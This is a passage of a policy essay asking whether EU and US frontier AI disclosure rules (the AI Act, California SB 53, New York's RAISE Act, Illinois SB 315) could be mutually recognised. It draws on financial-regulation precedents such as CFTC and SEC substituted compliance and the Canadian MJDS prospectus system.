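# Substituted compliance and mutual recognition: could EU and US frontier AI disclosure rules accept each other?

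## What it means to accept another jurisdiction's rules

Governments sometimes let a foreign firm meet a local rule by complying with its home country's rule. Stock exchanges, drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have used such arrangements for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models now have a reason to want one.

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a "frontier" model, as American laws call models of this class, and releases it in California and the European Union on the same day. SB 53, a 2025 California statute, requires the company to publish a transparency report on the model and a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act also requires it to assess and limit severe risks. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary July 2025 code for showing compliance with the Act, it writes a second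 framework and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The company may have run only one set of tests, but it writes them up twice, and both authorities can ask follow-up questions. Could either authority accept documents prepared for the other, or the other's judgement, in place of its own?

If neither jurisdiction accepts the other's rules, a company must comply with both. This follows the principle of national treatment, under which a foreign firm may enter a market on the same terms as a local one and so must follow the local rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, call this protective of sovereignty, since the host state may set any standard that does not discriminate against foreign firms.

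Harmonisation removes differences between jurisdictions' rules, but companies must still deal with each authority separately. California, New York and Illinois have come close to harmonising their rules; the law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls their statutes "substantially harmonized". Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, gives the example of a company that issues securities in two countries with identical disclosure requirements. It may still have to file with both commissions, pay both fees, hire counsel in both countries and answer two sets of questions from staff. An AI developer that has a serious incident faces much the same duplication in the American states.

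Recognition lets compliance with one jurisdiction's rules count as compliance with another's, even though the rules remain different. The terms for this vary by field and jurisdiction. American financial regulators use the term substituted compliance when the host regulator, which governs the market a firm is entering, treats the firm as meeting a host rule because it meets a comparable rule at home, where its home regulator supervises it. The European Commission adopts equivalence decisions, which declare that a foreign regime achieves the results of a given EU law. That law determines the decision's legal effects. An adequacy decision is the data-protection form of equivalence, and lets personal data leave the EU for a country whose protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. In a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's rules, test results, inspections or certificates.

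California's own statute includes a limited, domestic form of substituted compliance. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but not a foreign one, if its standards for reporting incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard counts as compliant with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard, and violates California law if it falls short. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

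### Who accepts, what they accept, and on what terms

Many of these arrangements are not mutual. The Commission makes equivalence and adequacy decisions unilaterally, and the foreign government need not grant anything in return. Verdier observes that recognition does not logically require reciprocity or a finding of equivalence; a host could recognise a foreign regime unilaterally and unconditionally, though that is not the usual pattern. So California and the EU could each, in principle, accept the other's documents without any action by the other side.

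What the host accepts also matters. Suppose the AI Office wanted to spare the San Francisco company some work. It could accept the rule, treating compliance with SB 53 as satisfying the corresponding European duty. It could accept only the document, so that the company submits its Californian framework and the AI Office checks it against European law. It could accept test results, and not ask the company to repeat an evaluation that a competent laboratory has already run. Or it could accept the supervision, and stop checking and rely on California to catch breaches. The last is a far bigger step than the others. Verdier separates earlier financial arrangements, which recognised foreign rules, from later ones, which recognise a foreign authority's supervision of firms. He finds the later kind harder to sustain because outsiders can read a rule more easily than they can see how well it is enforced.

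Nicolaidis and Shaffer draw a similar distinction between standards and "conformity assessment", the checking of a product or firm against a standard. Governments can choose any point between full harmonisation and full recognition for the content of rules, but not for checking. No world enforcement agency is in prospect, so each host must either do its own checking or rely on someone else's. A host can keep its own standard and let a home-country laboratory test against it, but the saving may be small because the assessors have to learn two standards and the firm still pays for tests under both.

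Acceptance usually comes with conditions, too. *Talking the Talk, or Walking the Walk?* (2008) describes the mutual recognition policy that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took up in the late 2000s. Under that policy, a foreign firm could follow its home rules instead of American ones if it submitted to the SEC's antifraud jurisdiction, so the SEC could still punish fraud. California could similarly accept a framework written for the EU and still take action against a developer that lied in it, because SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

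### What the EU and three American states ask of developers

Most of the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concerns particular uses of AI, such as exam scoring, hiring software and credit scoring, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk. Frontier models come under a separate part, on general-purpose models. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Providers that sign the Code of Practice document how they meet these duties in a company-wide Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report for each model. Providers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance some other way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the EU covers more models,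 more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state. The EU's computing threshold is lower, and its list of risks extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish its framework, comply with it, review it every year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a model, it must publish the transparency report, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.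 The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. According to AGORA's text of the statute, it must also keep the unredacted material for five years.

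Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's statute and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to produce safety plans and transparency reports, and report incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped a requirement for third-party audits that was in earlier drafts.

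Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, largely follows the other two states on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also restores the audit requirement. Each year, an independent third party must examine the developer's compliance with the statute and its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine says the framework duty also starts in 2028, while the law's disclosure and whistleblower provisions apply a year earlier. In deciding on recognition, a foreign regulator might give an audit report more weight than a framework or transparency report because someone other than the developer writes it.

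As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no disclosure statute for frontier models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", which would turn the states' approach into a single federal regime with licensed outside auditors and displace other state law. According to CSIS, an executive order issued that month created only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. The leading developers also have voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

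Neither the EU nor the US accepts compliance with the other's frontier AI disclosure rules. The closest either has come is a proposal, Illinois bill SB 3444 of February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the bill would have deemed a developer compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the basis for the Code of Practice. The governor signed a different bill, SB 315. OpenAI had asked California for a similar arrangement in 2025.

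GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three state laws pull American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act, and that the federal draft follows the same product-safety template. But the similarity it describes is mostly with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the centre concedes that general-purpose AI has a special carve-out that does not fit this template. CSIS provides more relevant evidence, finding four measures that recur across its nine frameworks: a safety framework, publication of that framework in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. That is enough common ground to make recognition a serious question, but it does not settle whether a regulator on one side would be right to rely on the other.

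### What a host gains and what it gives up

Countries often recognize each other's rules without deciding to. In an example from Nicolaidis and Shaffer, a country that imports Korean computer chips accepts that the factory operated under Korean environmental law. Until recently the same was true of AI models. The buyer's government had little control over how the developer had assessed a model's dangers before selling it. The new laws regulate that process, and once two governments regulate it at the same company, any recognition of each other's rules has to be deliberate.

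Deliberate recognition moves authority from the host to the home country on terms that the two sides set, which is why Nicolaidis and Shaffer say it is always "managed". They name four things the parties can adjust. The first is how alike the two systems must be before recognition begins. The second is how automatic acceptance is, since a host can accept every qualifying firm or keep a residual test for each. The third is scope. For example, a host might accept a foreign framework but insist on receiving incident reports itself. The fourth is the set of guarantees that operate afterwards, such as joint monitoring, dispute settlement, safeguards in individual cases and the right to cancel. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another, so two regimes that are not very alike may begin with a narrow scope and widen it as their regulators get to know each other's work.

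Recognition is attractive mainly because it spares firms duplicate procedures and governments the work of agreeing on a common text. According to Verdier, the European Commission took it up in the 1980s after realising that harmonising national rules for a common market would take decades at the existing pace. Recognition also lets each country keep a rule suited to its own circumstances and change it later. That seems an advantage for AI over fixing a single text now, because nobody yet knows which disclosures are useful.

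A host that accepts another jurisdiction's rules depends on a supervisor it neither appoints nor controls. Verdier identifies two problems with this. First, the home government bears the cost of supervising its exporters while foreigners get much of the protection, so it has an incentive to supervise less while keeping its access to the other market. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by shirking whatever the other does. Second, the host will struggle to notice the shirking, because it can read the foreign statute, but the expertise, independence, integrity and zeal of the people enforcing it are much harder to observe from abroad.

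European states handled both problems through institutions they already shared: the Commission monitored compliance and a court settled disputes. The EU and the United States share no such institutions, which leaves what Verdier calls the bilateral model. His example is the SEC's 2008 arrangement with Australia, in which the two sides compared their regimes beforehand, strengthened cooperation between supervisors and handled enforcement themselves. It stalled almost immediately, as the financial crisis unfolded. He expects such arrangements to work best between countries with similar regulatory aims and resources, and where exporting firms want them enough to lobby for them. He doubts that a powerful country can use such an arrangement to raise another country's standards, because opening its market increases its exposure to badly supervised firms before it has a good way to check on them.

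Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. The large developers operate in both the EU and the US and would welcome less paperwork, but disclosure duties add to their expenses and seldom keep them out of a market, so they have less to gain from recognition than stock exchanges and brokers did. Nicolaidis and Shaffer also observed twenty years ago that transatlantic recognition had proved impossible to extend to services regulated mostly by individual US states. Frontier AI disclosure is currently such a field, and the EU's counterparts would be an emergency services office in California, a financial regulator in New York and an emergency management agency in Illinois.

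## How US financial regulators decide that foreign rules are comparable

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and most other derivatives, have both had to work out in detail when a foreign rule is good enough. Most of their decisions concern swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. The decisions compare foreign and American duties one at a time, as a regulator would have to do with two AI disclosure laws.

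### The Australian experiment

The SEC began with stock exchanges and brokers. In 2007 two of its officials, Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, published a "blueprint" under which a foreign exchange or broker could serve American investors without registering with the SEC if its home rules and supervision were comparable. In one response, *A System of Selective Substitute Compliance*, the Harvard law professor Howell Jackson (2007) placed the article in a tradition of senior SEC officials proposing major initiatives in law reviews. He called the system "selective" because the SEC would choose which countries qualified rather than open the market generally. In an Australian response, *Substituted Compliance*, Tanzer (2007) wrote that the pressures behind the blueprint were challenging regulators across the world.

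Australia became the first partner in August 2008, when the two governments signed an arrangement setting out how each would consider exempting the other's exchanges and brokers. The arrangement did not itself grant any exemptions. Lehman Brothers failed three weeks after the signing, and the project stalled, as Verdier describes.

The SEC's programme was easy to abandon because it offered foreign exchanges new access to a market, and they were no worse off than before if the SEC lost interest. The swaps programme that followed was harder to drop because Congress had by then imposed American duties on foreign firms that were already trading with Americans. Frontier AI developers are closer to the position of those swaps firms, since they already owe duties in both markets.

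### Two rulebooks for one swap

Before the 2008 crisis, a unit of the American insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults on mortgage-related debt, much of it through London. When the losses came, American taxpayers rescued the parent company. Congress concluded that swaps booked abroad could still do damage at home. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it applied the new swap rules to foreign activities with a "direct and significant connection" to American commerce. The CFTC (2013) counted 68 rules and orders that it had completed under the Act in three years. The duties on swap dealers covered every registered dealer, wherever it was located. (The SEC received the smaller market in security-based swaps, which depend on a single company's securities or loans or on a narrow index of them.)

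The EU wrote its own law, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), which entered into force in August 2012. A German bank that traded swaps with an American fund might then have to confirm, value and record the trade, and report disputes about it, under both laws.

The CFTC was reluctant to defer to foreign rules. According to *CFTC relaxes cross-border rules after commissioner backlash*, its chairman, Gary Gensler, relented on substituted compliance to get proposed guidance past his fellow commissioners. FX Markets' *CFTC cross-border rules slammed as ‘rushed’* described the outcomes-based approach in the final guidance of July 2013 as a concession to foreign dealers, though lawyers found the guidance confusing.

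In September 2013 the G20 leaders, meeting in St Petersburg, agreed that regulators should be able to defer to each other where the quality of their rules and enforcement justified it, based on similar outcomes. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which sets standards for securities regulators, has since tried to develop methods for this. In 2015 it sorted the available tools into national treatment, recognition and passporting, in which one licence is valid in several countries. In 2020 it published good practices for deference, which again favoured comparing outcomes. Neither the G20 nor IOSCO could settle how similar the outcomes must be, or whether to compare whole regimes, broad categories or single rules.

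### How the CFTC makes a determination

The process starts with an application, and the applicant does much of the research. For the EU, the European Commission and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) applied jointly on May 7, 2013, updated the application in August and corrected it in November. The CFTC decided on December 20. The CFTC treats an application as a representation that the foreign laws are in force and that the applicant has described them accurately and completely. It gives the foreign regulators a chance to correct the description, and warns that a determination based on an inaccurate description may be invalid. It also expects to be told about later material changes. Some of the European provisions were directives, which each member state must write into its own law, so the CFTC relied on an assurance that the relevant countries had done this without any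 material change.

The CFTC then sorts the duties it imposes into groups. "Entity-level" duties apply to the firm as a whole, such as having a chief compliance officer, managing risk and keeping records. "Transaction-level" duties apply to trades, such as confirming them promptly and reconciling the two parties' books. In December 2013 the CFTC accepted entity-level rules from Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland, but transaction-level rules only from the EU and Japan.

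Within each group, the regulator assesses one duty at a time. It summarises the American requirement, states the regulatory objective behind it, lists the foreign provisions the applicant has put forward, and decides whether they meet the objective. It considers the scope, objectives and comprehensiveness of the foreign requirement, and the foreign regulator's programme for supervising compliance and authority to enforce. It calls this approach "outcome-based", meaning that the foreign requirements need not be identical to the American ones.

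The American rule on risk management, for example, has many requirements, including that a dealer set limits on its risks, have senior managers review them every quarter, and assess new products before trading them. The CFTC said the rule's objective was to prevent a dealer's failure, which could harm its trading partners and the wider system. It then named four critical elements: categories of risk, approved limits for each, an independent risk unit, and periodic oversight by the dealer's leadership. It found all four in European law and accepted the programme as comparable.

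The American rule also requires a quarterly report on risk exposures, with a copy to the CFTC, but the European rules required reports to senior management only "at least annually". The CFTC therefore excluded the quarterly report from its finding and told dealers to produce and send it in addition to following the European rules. The CFTC made three more exceptions of this kind in the entity-level decision. A dealer must certify its annual compliance report and send it to the CFTC, give American officials information about its swaps on request, and let them inspect its records.

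All four exceptions concern information reaching the American authorities. The CFTC reasoned that it could not meet the objective of its record-keeping rules if only the home regulator could see the records. It was fairly generous about the substance of what a firm does internally. A frontier AI disclosure law consists largely of the kind of duty that the CFTC was least willing to give up, but the CFTC's treatment of the annual compliance report suggests that one report could satisfy both regulators. The CFTC accepted the report that European law already required, so long as the dealer certified it and sent a copy, generally in English. The dealer did not have to write a second report to an American template.

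The CFTC declined to make a finding where it found no European law to compare, as with mandatory clearing and real-time public reporting of trades. It also kept its power to examine and punish dealers that relied on the determinations. In practice, it depends on the home regulator to oversee the substituted rules and concentrates its own examinations on the duties that still fall under US rules.

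Under a restriction in a footnote, a dealer can rely on a foreign rule only if the rule legally binds it. This would be awkward for AI because the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, although the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are binding. An American regulator that copied the CFTC's approach would have to recognise the Act's duties, and then decide whether following the Code was good enough evidence of meeting them.

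### The same duty under two tests

The choice of test can change the answer, most clearly for trade records. The American rule requires a dealer to keep everything needed to reconstruct a swap, including recordings of the telephone calls that led to it. According to the EU's description in the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013), the European rules required records that let a regulator reconstruct each key stage of a transaction. They did not yet require recorded calls, although a proposal was under negotiation.

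In a rule-by-rule comparison, the European rules fail because their list of required records is missing an item that the American list includes. In an outcomes-based comparison, the test is whether a regulator could reconstruct a trade from the records. The CFTC found that a regulator could, and that the European rules generally met the objective. It accepted the European recordkeeping rules but excluded the two provisions on oral communications, so dealers still had to follow the American rule on recording calls.

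This can be defended, because the CFTC also wanted the records for investigations of illegal activity, and a telephone call may be the only evidence of what a trader intended. But the defence relies on defining the objective more narrowly. The European rules meet the objective of reconstructing a trade, but not that of recovering what people said before it. The result of an outcomes-based test therefore depends on how narrowly the host regulator defines the outcome.

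The CFTC's findings on four duties show how far it moved from a line-by-line comparison, which the European rules would have failed each time:

| Duty | American rule | European rule in 2013 | CFTC's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Enough to reconstruct each trade, with recorded calls | Enough to reconstruct each key stage, without recorded calls | Comparable, except for the calls |
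| Reporting valuation disputes | Above $20 million, after three or five business days | Above €15 million, after 15 business days | Comparable |
| Risk reports to senior managers | Quarterly, with a copy to the CFTC | At least annually | Quarterly reports still due |
| Monitoring limits on the size of positions | Specific procedures with an early warning system | General monitoring of legal compliance | Comparable |

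The CFTC found European and American rules on reporting disputes over a swap's value comparable, even though a European regulator might hear of a dispute two or more weeks later than an American one would. Its reason was that both sets of rules were designed to get disputes noticed and resolved in good time. American regulators have therefore not treated a different number of days as decisive in itself. Deadlines for reporting AI incidents differ by similar multiples, since California normally allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours. The CFTC's finding doesn't make those deadlines interchangeable, because an AI incident may be more urgent than a dispute over a swap's value.

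Scott O'Malia, the only commissioner to vote against the December 2013 determinations, thought they had not moved far enough. He criticized their "narrow rule-by-rule approach" and pointed out that an international group of derivatives regulators had agreed that year to compare rules by broad category. He was right that the determinations were organized rule by rule and that the CFTC had left some of the hardest comparisons for later. But for the duties it did compare, the CFTC accepted differences that a strict rule-by-rule test would have rejected.

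### How the SEC's outcomes test produced pages of conditions

The SEC makes these decisions under Rule 3a71-6, and its first concerned Germany. BaFin, the German financial regulator, applied in November 2020, and the SEC issued its order on December 22. Under the rule, the SEC takes a "holistic approach" that compares regulatory outcomes rather than requiring each rule to match (Federal Register, 2020). The two regulators must also have a memorandum of understanding on supervision and enforcement before the SEC can accept compliance with the foreign rules, whereas the CFTC had been willing to decide while it was still negotiating its own memorandum.

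The resulting order names dozens of articles of European and German law. For internal risk management alone, a firm must comply with provisions from five pieces of European legislation and several sections of two German statutes.

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), an American trade body, asked the SEC for a shorter list of required provisions. It proposed that firms should have to follow only EMIR when confirming trades, as under the CFTC's approach. The SEC replied that a second European law, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, specified information that EMIR did not, and that a holistic comparison should reflect all of a jurisdiction's relevant requirements. This broader comparison gave firms more foreign provisions to comply with, because a regulator that finds an outcome comparable based on several provisions together will want the firm to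 be subject to all of them.

Other conditions covered specific gaps in European rules. American law requires a dealer to give certain customers a "daily mark", its valuation of their swap. Europe had no such rule, but it did require some parties to reconcile their portfolios, including valuations, every business day if they had at least 500 contracts outstanding with each other. The SEC therefore accepted European compliance for portfolios that the dealer was required to reconcile daily and did reconcile daily, and kept the American rule for the rest.

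SIFMA suggested that other European duties would be enough for customers outside the United States, since firms already had to value their contracts, exchange collateral based on those valuations, and report to central databases called trade repositories. The SEC rejected each suggestion because the customer might not get the figure. Firms did not have to disclose the valuations, the collateral reflected a whole set of contracts, and a customer might struggle to get data from several repositories it had no relationship with. An AI regulator would face the same problem if one law required publication and the other required only a confidential report, because the public would receive the company's analysis under only one law, even if the company did the same analysis for both.

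The SEC made some concessions. It had proposed to keep a US duty to disclose certain facts about insolvency, but after objections it kept the duty only for American customers. It let banks present financial information under their home accounting standards. It accepted the European schedule for reporting disputes, provided that firms sent the SEC the same reports. But it refused to extend substituted compliance to its antifraud rules or to antitrust provisions, and it required annual compliance reports in English, certified under penalty of law.

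The SEC lists the relevant German rules in detail partly for enforcement. If a firm breaks a German rule it relies on, the SEC can treat this as a breach of the corresponding American requirement, so it has to know which German rules count. The breach does not automatically end the arrangement. When SIFMA asked the SEC to limit the lists with phrases such as "relating to risk management", the SEC refused because the wording would create uncertainty about what firms had to follow.

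The SEC examined German supervision less closely in the order. Rule 3a71-6 requires it to consider how effectively the foreign authority supervises and enforces, so that it does not rely on rules that look good only on paper. The SEC asks whether firms really have to follow the rules and face consequences if they don't, and it answered this using information about the authority and practices of BaFin and the European Central Bank. According to the Federal Register text, it does not have to judge whether German or American enforcement is better. This test is a reasonable minimum, but it only partly addresses Verdier's worry that a host cannot easily see from abroad how zealously a home regulator works.

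### Decisions since 2020

The next order was for France. Patel's *SEC Grants Substituted Compliance Determination for France* notes that it was the first to cover capital and margin, the financial cushions that firms must hold and the collateral they must collect. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Spain followed in 2021. In October of that year the SEC's *Amended and Restated Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2021) replaced the first order, for Germany, after ten months, and the SEC also amended the French and British orders. Patel's *SEC Acts on Substituted Compliance for German, French, UK, and Spanish SBSDs* lists changes to the German conditions on risk control, compliance reports and customer protection, as well as new coverage of capital and margin.

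The CFTC put much of its cross-border guidance into a binding rule, 17 CFR 23.23, in September 2020. The rule lets the CFTC accept foreign standards that differ from its own but produce comparable outcomes, and directs it to consider the foreign authority's ability to supervise and enforce them. A firm that complies with an accepted foreign standard counts as complying with the American one, and if it breaches the foreign standard, the CFTC can bring a case under American law. Earlier comparability determinations remained in effect, and a staff advisory cites those of December 2013 alongside the new rule.

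The CFTC could not assess foreign capital rules in 2013 because it had not finished its own for swap dealers. In 2024 it issued capital determinations for Japan, Mexico, the EU and the United Kingdom. The process was slow. The CFTC had proposed the Mexico determination in December 2022, according to its *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* for that country. A firm must notify the CFTC before relying on one of these orders, and the CFTC (2024) gave firms an extra 180 days to meet several conditions that created new obligations.

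In May 2026 the CFTC accepted European capital and financial reporting rules for certain French dealers that fall under the EU's regime for investment firms. The summary of the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance for French Nonbank Swap Dealers* (2026) names only one beneficiary, Goldman Sachs Paris. So regulators can make a formal comparison even when few firms would benefit, which is encouraging for frontier AI, where only a handful of developers would use one.

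Firms also need to know whether an arrangement covers them. Baker McKenzie's *United States CFTC harmonizes cross border rules* (2025) explains that the same company could face three CFTC definitions of a "US person", depending on which swap rule applied. In December 2025 CFTC staff said they would let firms use the 2020 definition throughout. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Relief on Cross-Border "U.S. Person" Definition for Swap Dealers* reports that three trade associations had requested the change, arguing that the overlap forced firms to ask trading partners repeatedly to declare their status. State AI laws could cause the same problem if each defined a covered developer or model slightly differently.

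### The dispute over clearing houses

In the cases above, a foreign authority or firm made a request and an American agency decided. The two sides were more equal in the dispute over clearing houses, because each needed something from the other. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative, pays if either defaults, and collects margin from its members to protect itself. European banks used American clearing houses heavily, and they faced much higher capital charges on that business unless the EU recognised those clearing houses through an equivalence decision, which a later section describes. European clearing houses serving American customers had to register with the CFTC and follow its rules as well as EMIR.

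The EU and the US disagreed for about three years, mainly over margin on exchange-traded derivatives. European law required enough margin to cover two days of price movements, while American law required enough for one. Compared rule by rule, the American standard was less strict. But American clearing houses collected margin on each customer's position separately (gross), while European ones could let customers' opposite positions cancel out before calculating margin (net). Depending on how far the positions offset each other, the American method could produce more margin in total.

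In February 2016 the European commissioner Jonathan Hill and the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, announced a common approach. The EU would accept the American method for customers. The gross calculation did not make up the difference for clearing members' own positions, so American clearing houses that wanted recognition would have to collect two days' margin on those. They would also need safeguards against margin calls that worsen a market panic, and enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members. American agricultural derivatives were left out. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2016), published that March, in turn let European clearing houses meet many CFTC requirements by following EMIR.

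In the settlement, the EU attached its conditions to the clearing houses' internal rules. Each clearing house could meet them by adopting a stricter rule, so neither Congress nor the CFTC had to change American margin law. AI developers also write the frameworks that bind them. If California's law omitted a risk that the EU cared about, the AI Office could ask a company to cover it in its framework, and California would not have to change its law.

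### Does deference start a race to the bottom?

Critics of deference fear that firms will move business to wherever the accepted rules are weakest. A bank with subsidiaries in ten countries can choose which one signs a swap, but losses on the swap may still reach the parent. Gensler often made this case as CFTC chairman, citing AIG's London business and hedge funds that American firms had set up in the Cayman Islands. If firms did move, governments might compete for their business by relaxing the rules. This resembles the weak incentive to supervise exporters that Verdier describes, except that firms add pressure by threatening to move.

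Supporters can reply that a comparability test sets a minimum standard. A country that relaxes its rules too far loses recognition, and its firms then have to comply with the American rules directly. In the German case, the SEC said that comparability was essential to a level playing field with other foreign dealers and with American dealers, who cannot use substituted compliance. The supporters' argument is sound for the rules in force on the day of the decision but weaker afterwards, because the CFTC expects applicants to report their own legal changes, and enforcement may decline without any legal change to report.

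Refusing to defer to foreign rules can also move business elsewhere. During the German case, SIFMA told the SEC that many foreign dealers might bar their American staff from working on certain trades with foreign customers to avoid the daily mark rule. This was a lobbyist's prediction, and the SEC did not change its position. But the CFTC has acknowledged the general problem. After a court sent back a group of its swap rules for a fuller account of their costs and benefits abroad, the CFTC (2016) listed substituted compliance among its efforts to reduce the costs.

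The race-to-the-bottom argument applies only partly to AI. A bank can quickly book a swap through another subsidiary, but a developer that sells a model in California and the EU has duties in both, wherever it trained the model. Recognition would loosen this constraint if it let the developer choose among several accepted regimes. The SEC prevented banks from making such a choice by requiring that a firm be legally subject to the German and EU rules and, where EU law divides enforcement among member states, that BaFin be the responsible authority.

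## Accepting a foreign disclosure document: Canadian prospectuses and international accounting standards

Since 1991 many Canadian companies have been able to sell shares in the United States using a prospectus written for Canadian regulators. This is the closest precedent for AI disclosure, because the SEC accepts a published document. In 2007 the SEC also agreed to accept foreign companies' accounts under international standards, without asking the companies to restate the figures under American ones.

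### A Canadian prospectus under an American cover

A company that sells shares to the public normally has to register them and publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. In the 1980s, a Canadian company raising money in both Canada and the United States had to satisfy both countries' rules, and regulators in each country reviewed its documents on their own timetables. Richard Breeden (1991), in his *Opening Statement* as SEC chairman on the new Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS), said the expense might lead a company to exclude American shareholders from takeover offers, or from offers of new shares to existing holders. The American rules did not protect these shareholders, who received neither the disclosure nor the offer.

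Canada was a convenient place to start because it supplied more of the foreign companies in American public markets than any other country. Canadian companies had made 54 registered public offerings in the United States in 1989 and 1990, worth about $11.9 billion. Breeden also cited Canada's strong regulatory tradition and its highly developed accounting and auditing standards. The arrangement also let American companies use their SEC documents in Canada, and the SEC's half would take effect only when the Canadian authorities had adopted theirs.

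Those authorities were provincial, since Canada had no national securities regulator. Officials from Ontario and Quebec, whose commissions had jurisdiction over more than 92% of Canadian trading by value, attended the SEC's meeting. According to the British Columbia Securities Commission's *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (1998), the provinces acted through a common policy, which they replaced in 1998 with a national instrument that each jurisdiction implements. The Canadian case suggests that state-level regulation, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer saw as an obstacle on the American side, need not prevent recognition if the regional regulators agree on one text and carry it out together.

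The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) lists the conditions for using Form F-10, the main form for selling shares under the system. A company must be incorporated in Canada, have reported to Canadian securities regulators for the previous 12 months and be up to date with its reports. Outside investors must hold at least $75 million of its shares. It must also be a "foreign private issuer", a status that a foreign company loses if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and its leadership, assets or administration is also mainly in the United States. These conditions exclude new and very small companies, and companies that are incorporated in Canada but otherwise mostly American.

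Form F-10 consists largely of the prospectus the company prepared under Canadian rules, with a limited set of American disclosures added. Form 40-F works the same way for annual reporting. It contains the company's Canadian annual information form, its audited accounts and management's discussion of the results, and the company files it with the SEC on the day the same information is due in Canada. The period covered also follows Canadian rules, which ordinarily require two years of audited accounts, whereas the SEC requires three from most other foreign companies.

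Between annual reports, the company sends the SEC copies of whatever it has already made public at home, filed with a stock exchange or distributed to its shareholders, under a cover called Form 6-K. The SEC can keep this disclosure rule short because Canadian law and the exchange already specify which events are important enough to report.

Canadian regulators also do most of the checking. *Leveraging the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, a guide by the law firm MLT Aikins, explains that the SEC generally defers to their review of a prospectus, so an American registration can take effect in as few as three or four business days. The SEC therefore relies on Canadian supervision as well as Canadian rules. It had some protection in 1991 because it already knew the Canadian regulators, having signed a memorandum of understanding on enforcement with them in 1988.

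### What the company still owes in the United States

The MJDS does not extend deference to enforcement. American criminal and civil antifraud law covers every security offered or traded in the United States under the system, whichever country's rules governed the prospectus. A Canadian company that misleads American investors cannot defend itself by showing that a Canadian regulator cleared the prospectus.

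A right to sue is of little use if the company is out of legal reach, so the SEC attached procedural conditions. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025), a company using the system must appoint a US agent to receive legal papers, consent to the service of administrative subpoenas and promise to help with SEC inquiries. These conditions cost little compared with writing a second prospectus, and they would cost just as little for an AI developer whose framework a foreign regulator had accepted.

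Congress later added duties that nobody had negotiated with Canada. After accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC applied many of the resulting rules to Canadian companies. Their senior executives must certify the annual report, and their auditors must meet American independence rules. The companies must also report on their internal controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an auditor must give an opinion on those controls. According to the SEC's manual, its staff review Canadian filings under the Act as they would anyone else's.

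A Canadian company still writes one main annual report to Canadian rules, but it must now attach a good deal of American material for US investors, so the arrangement saves it less than it did in 1991. An agreement to accept a foreign document does not stop the host legislature from adding requirements, and a political reaction to an AI disaster could easily lead it to do so.

### Why the accounts needed translating

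The SEC's largest exception concerned the accounts. A company selling shares under the MJDS had to reconcile its figures to US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). This meant starting with profit and shareholders' equity under the home country's rules and adjusting them item by item to reach the US GAAP figures.

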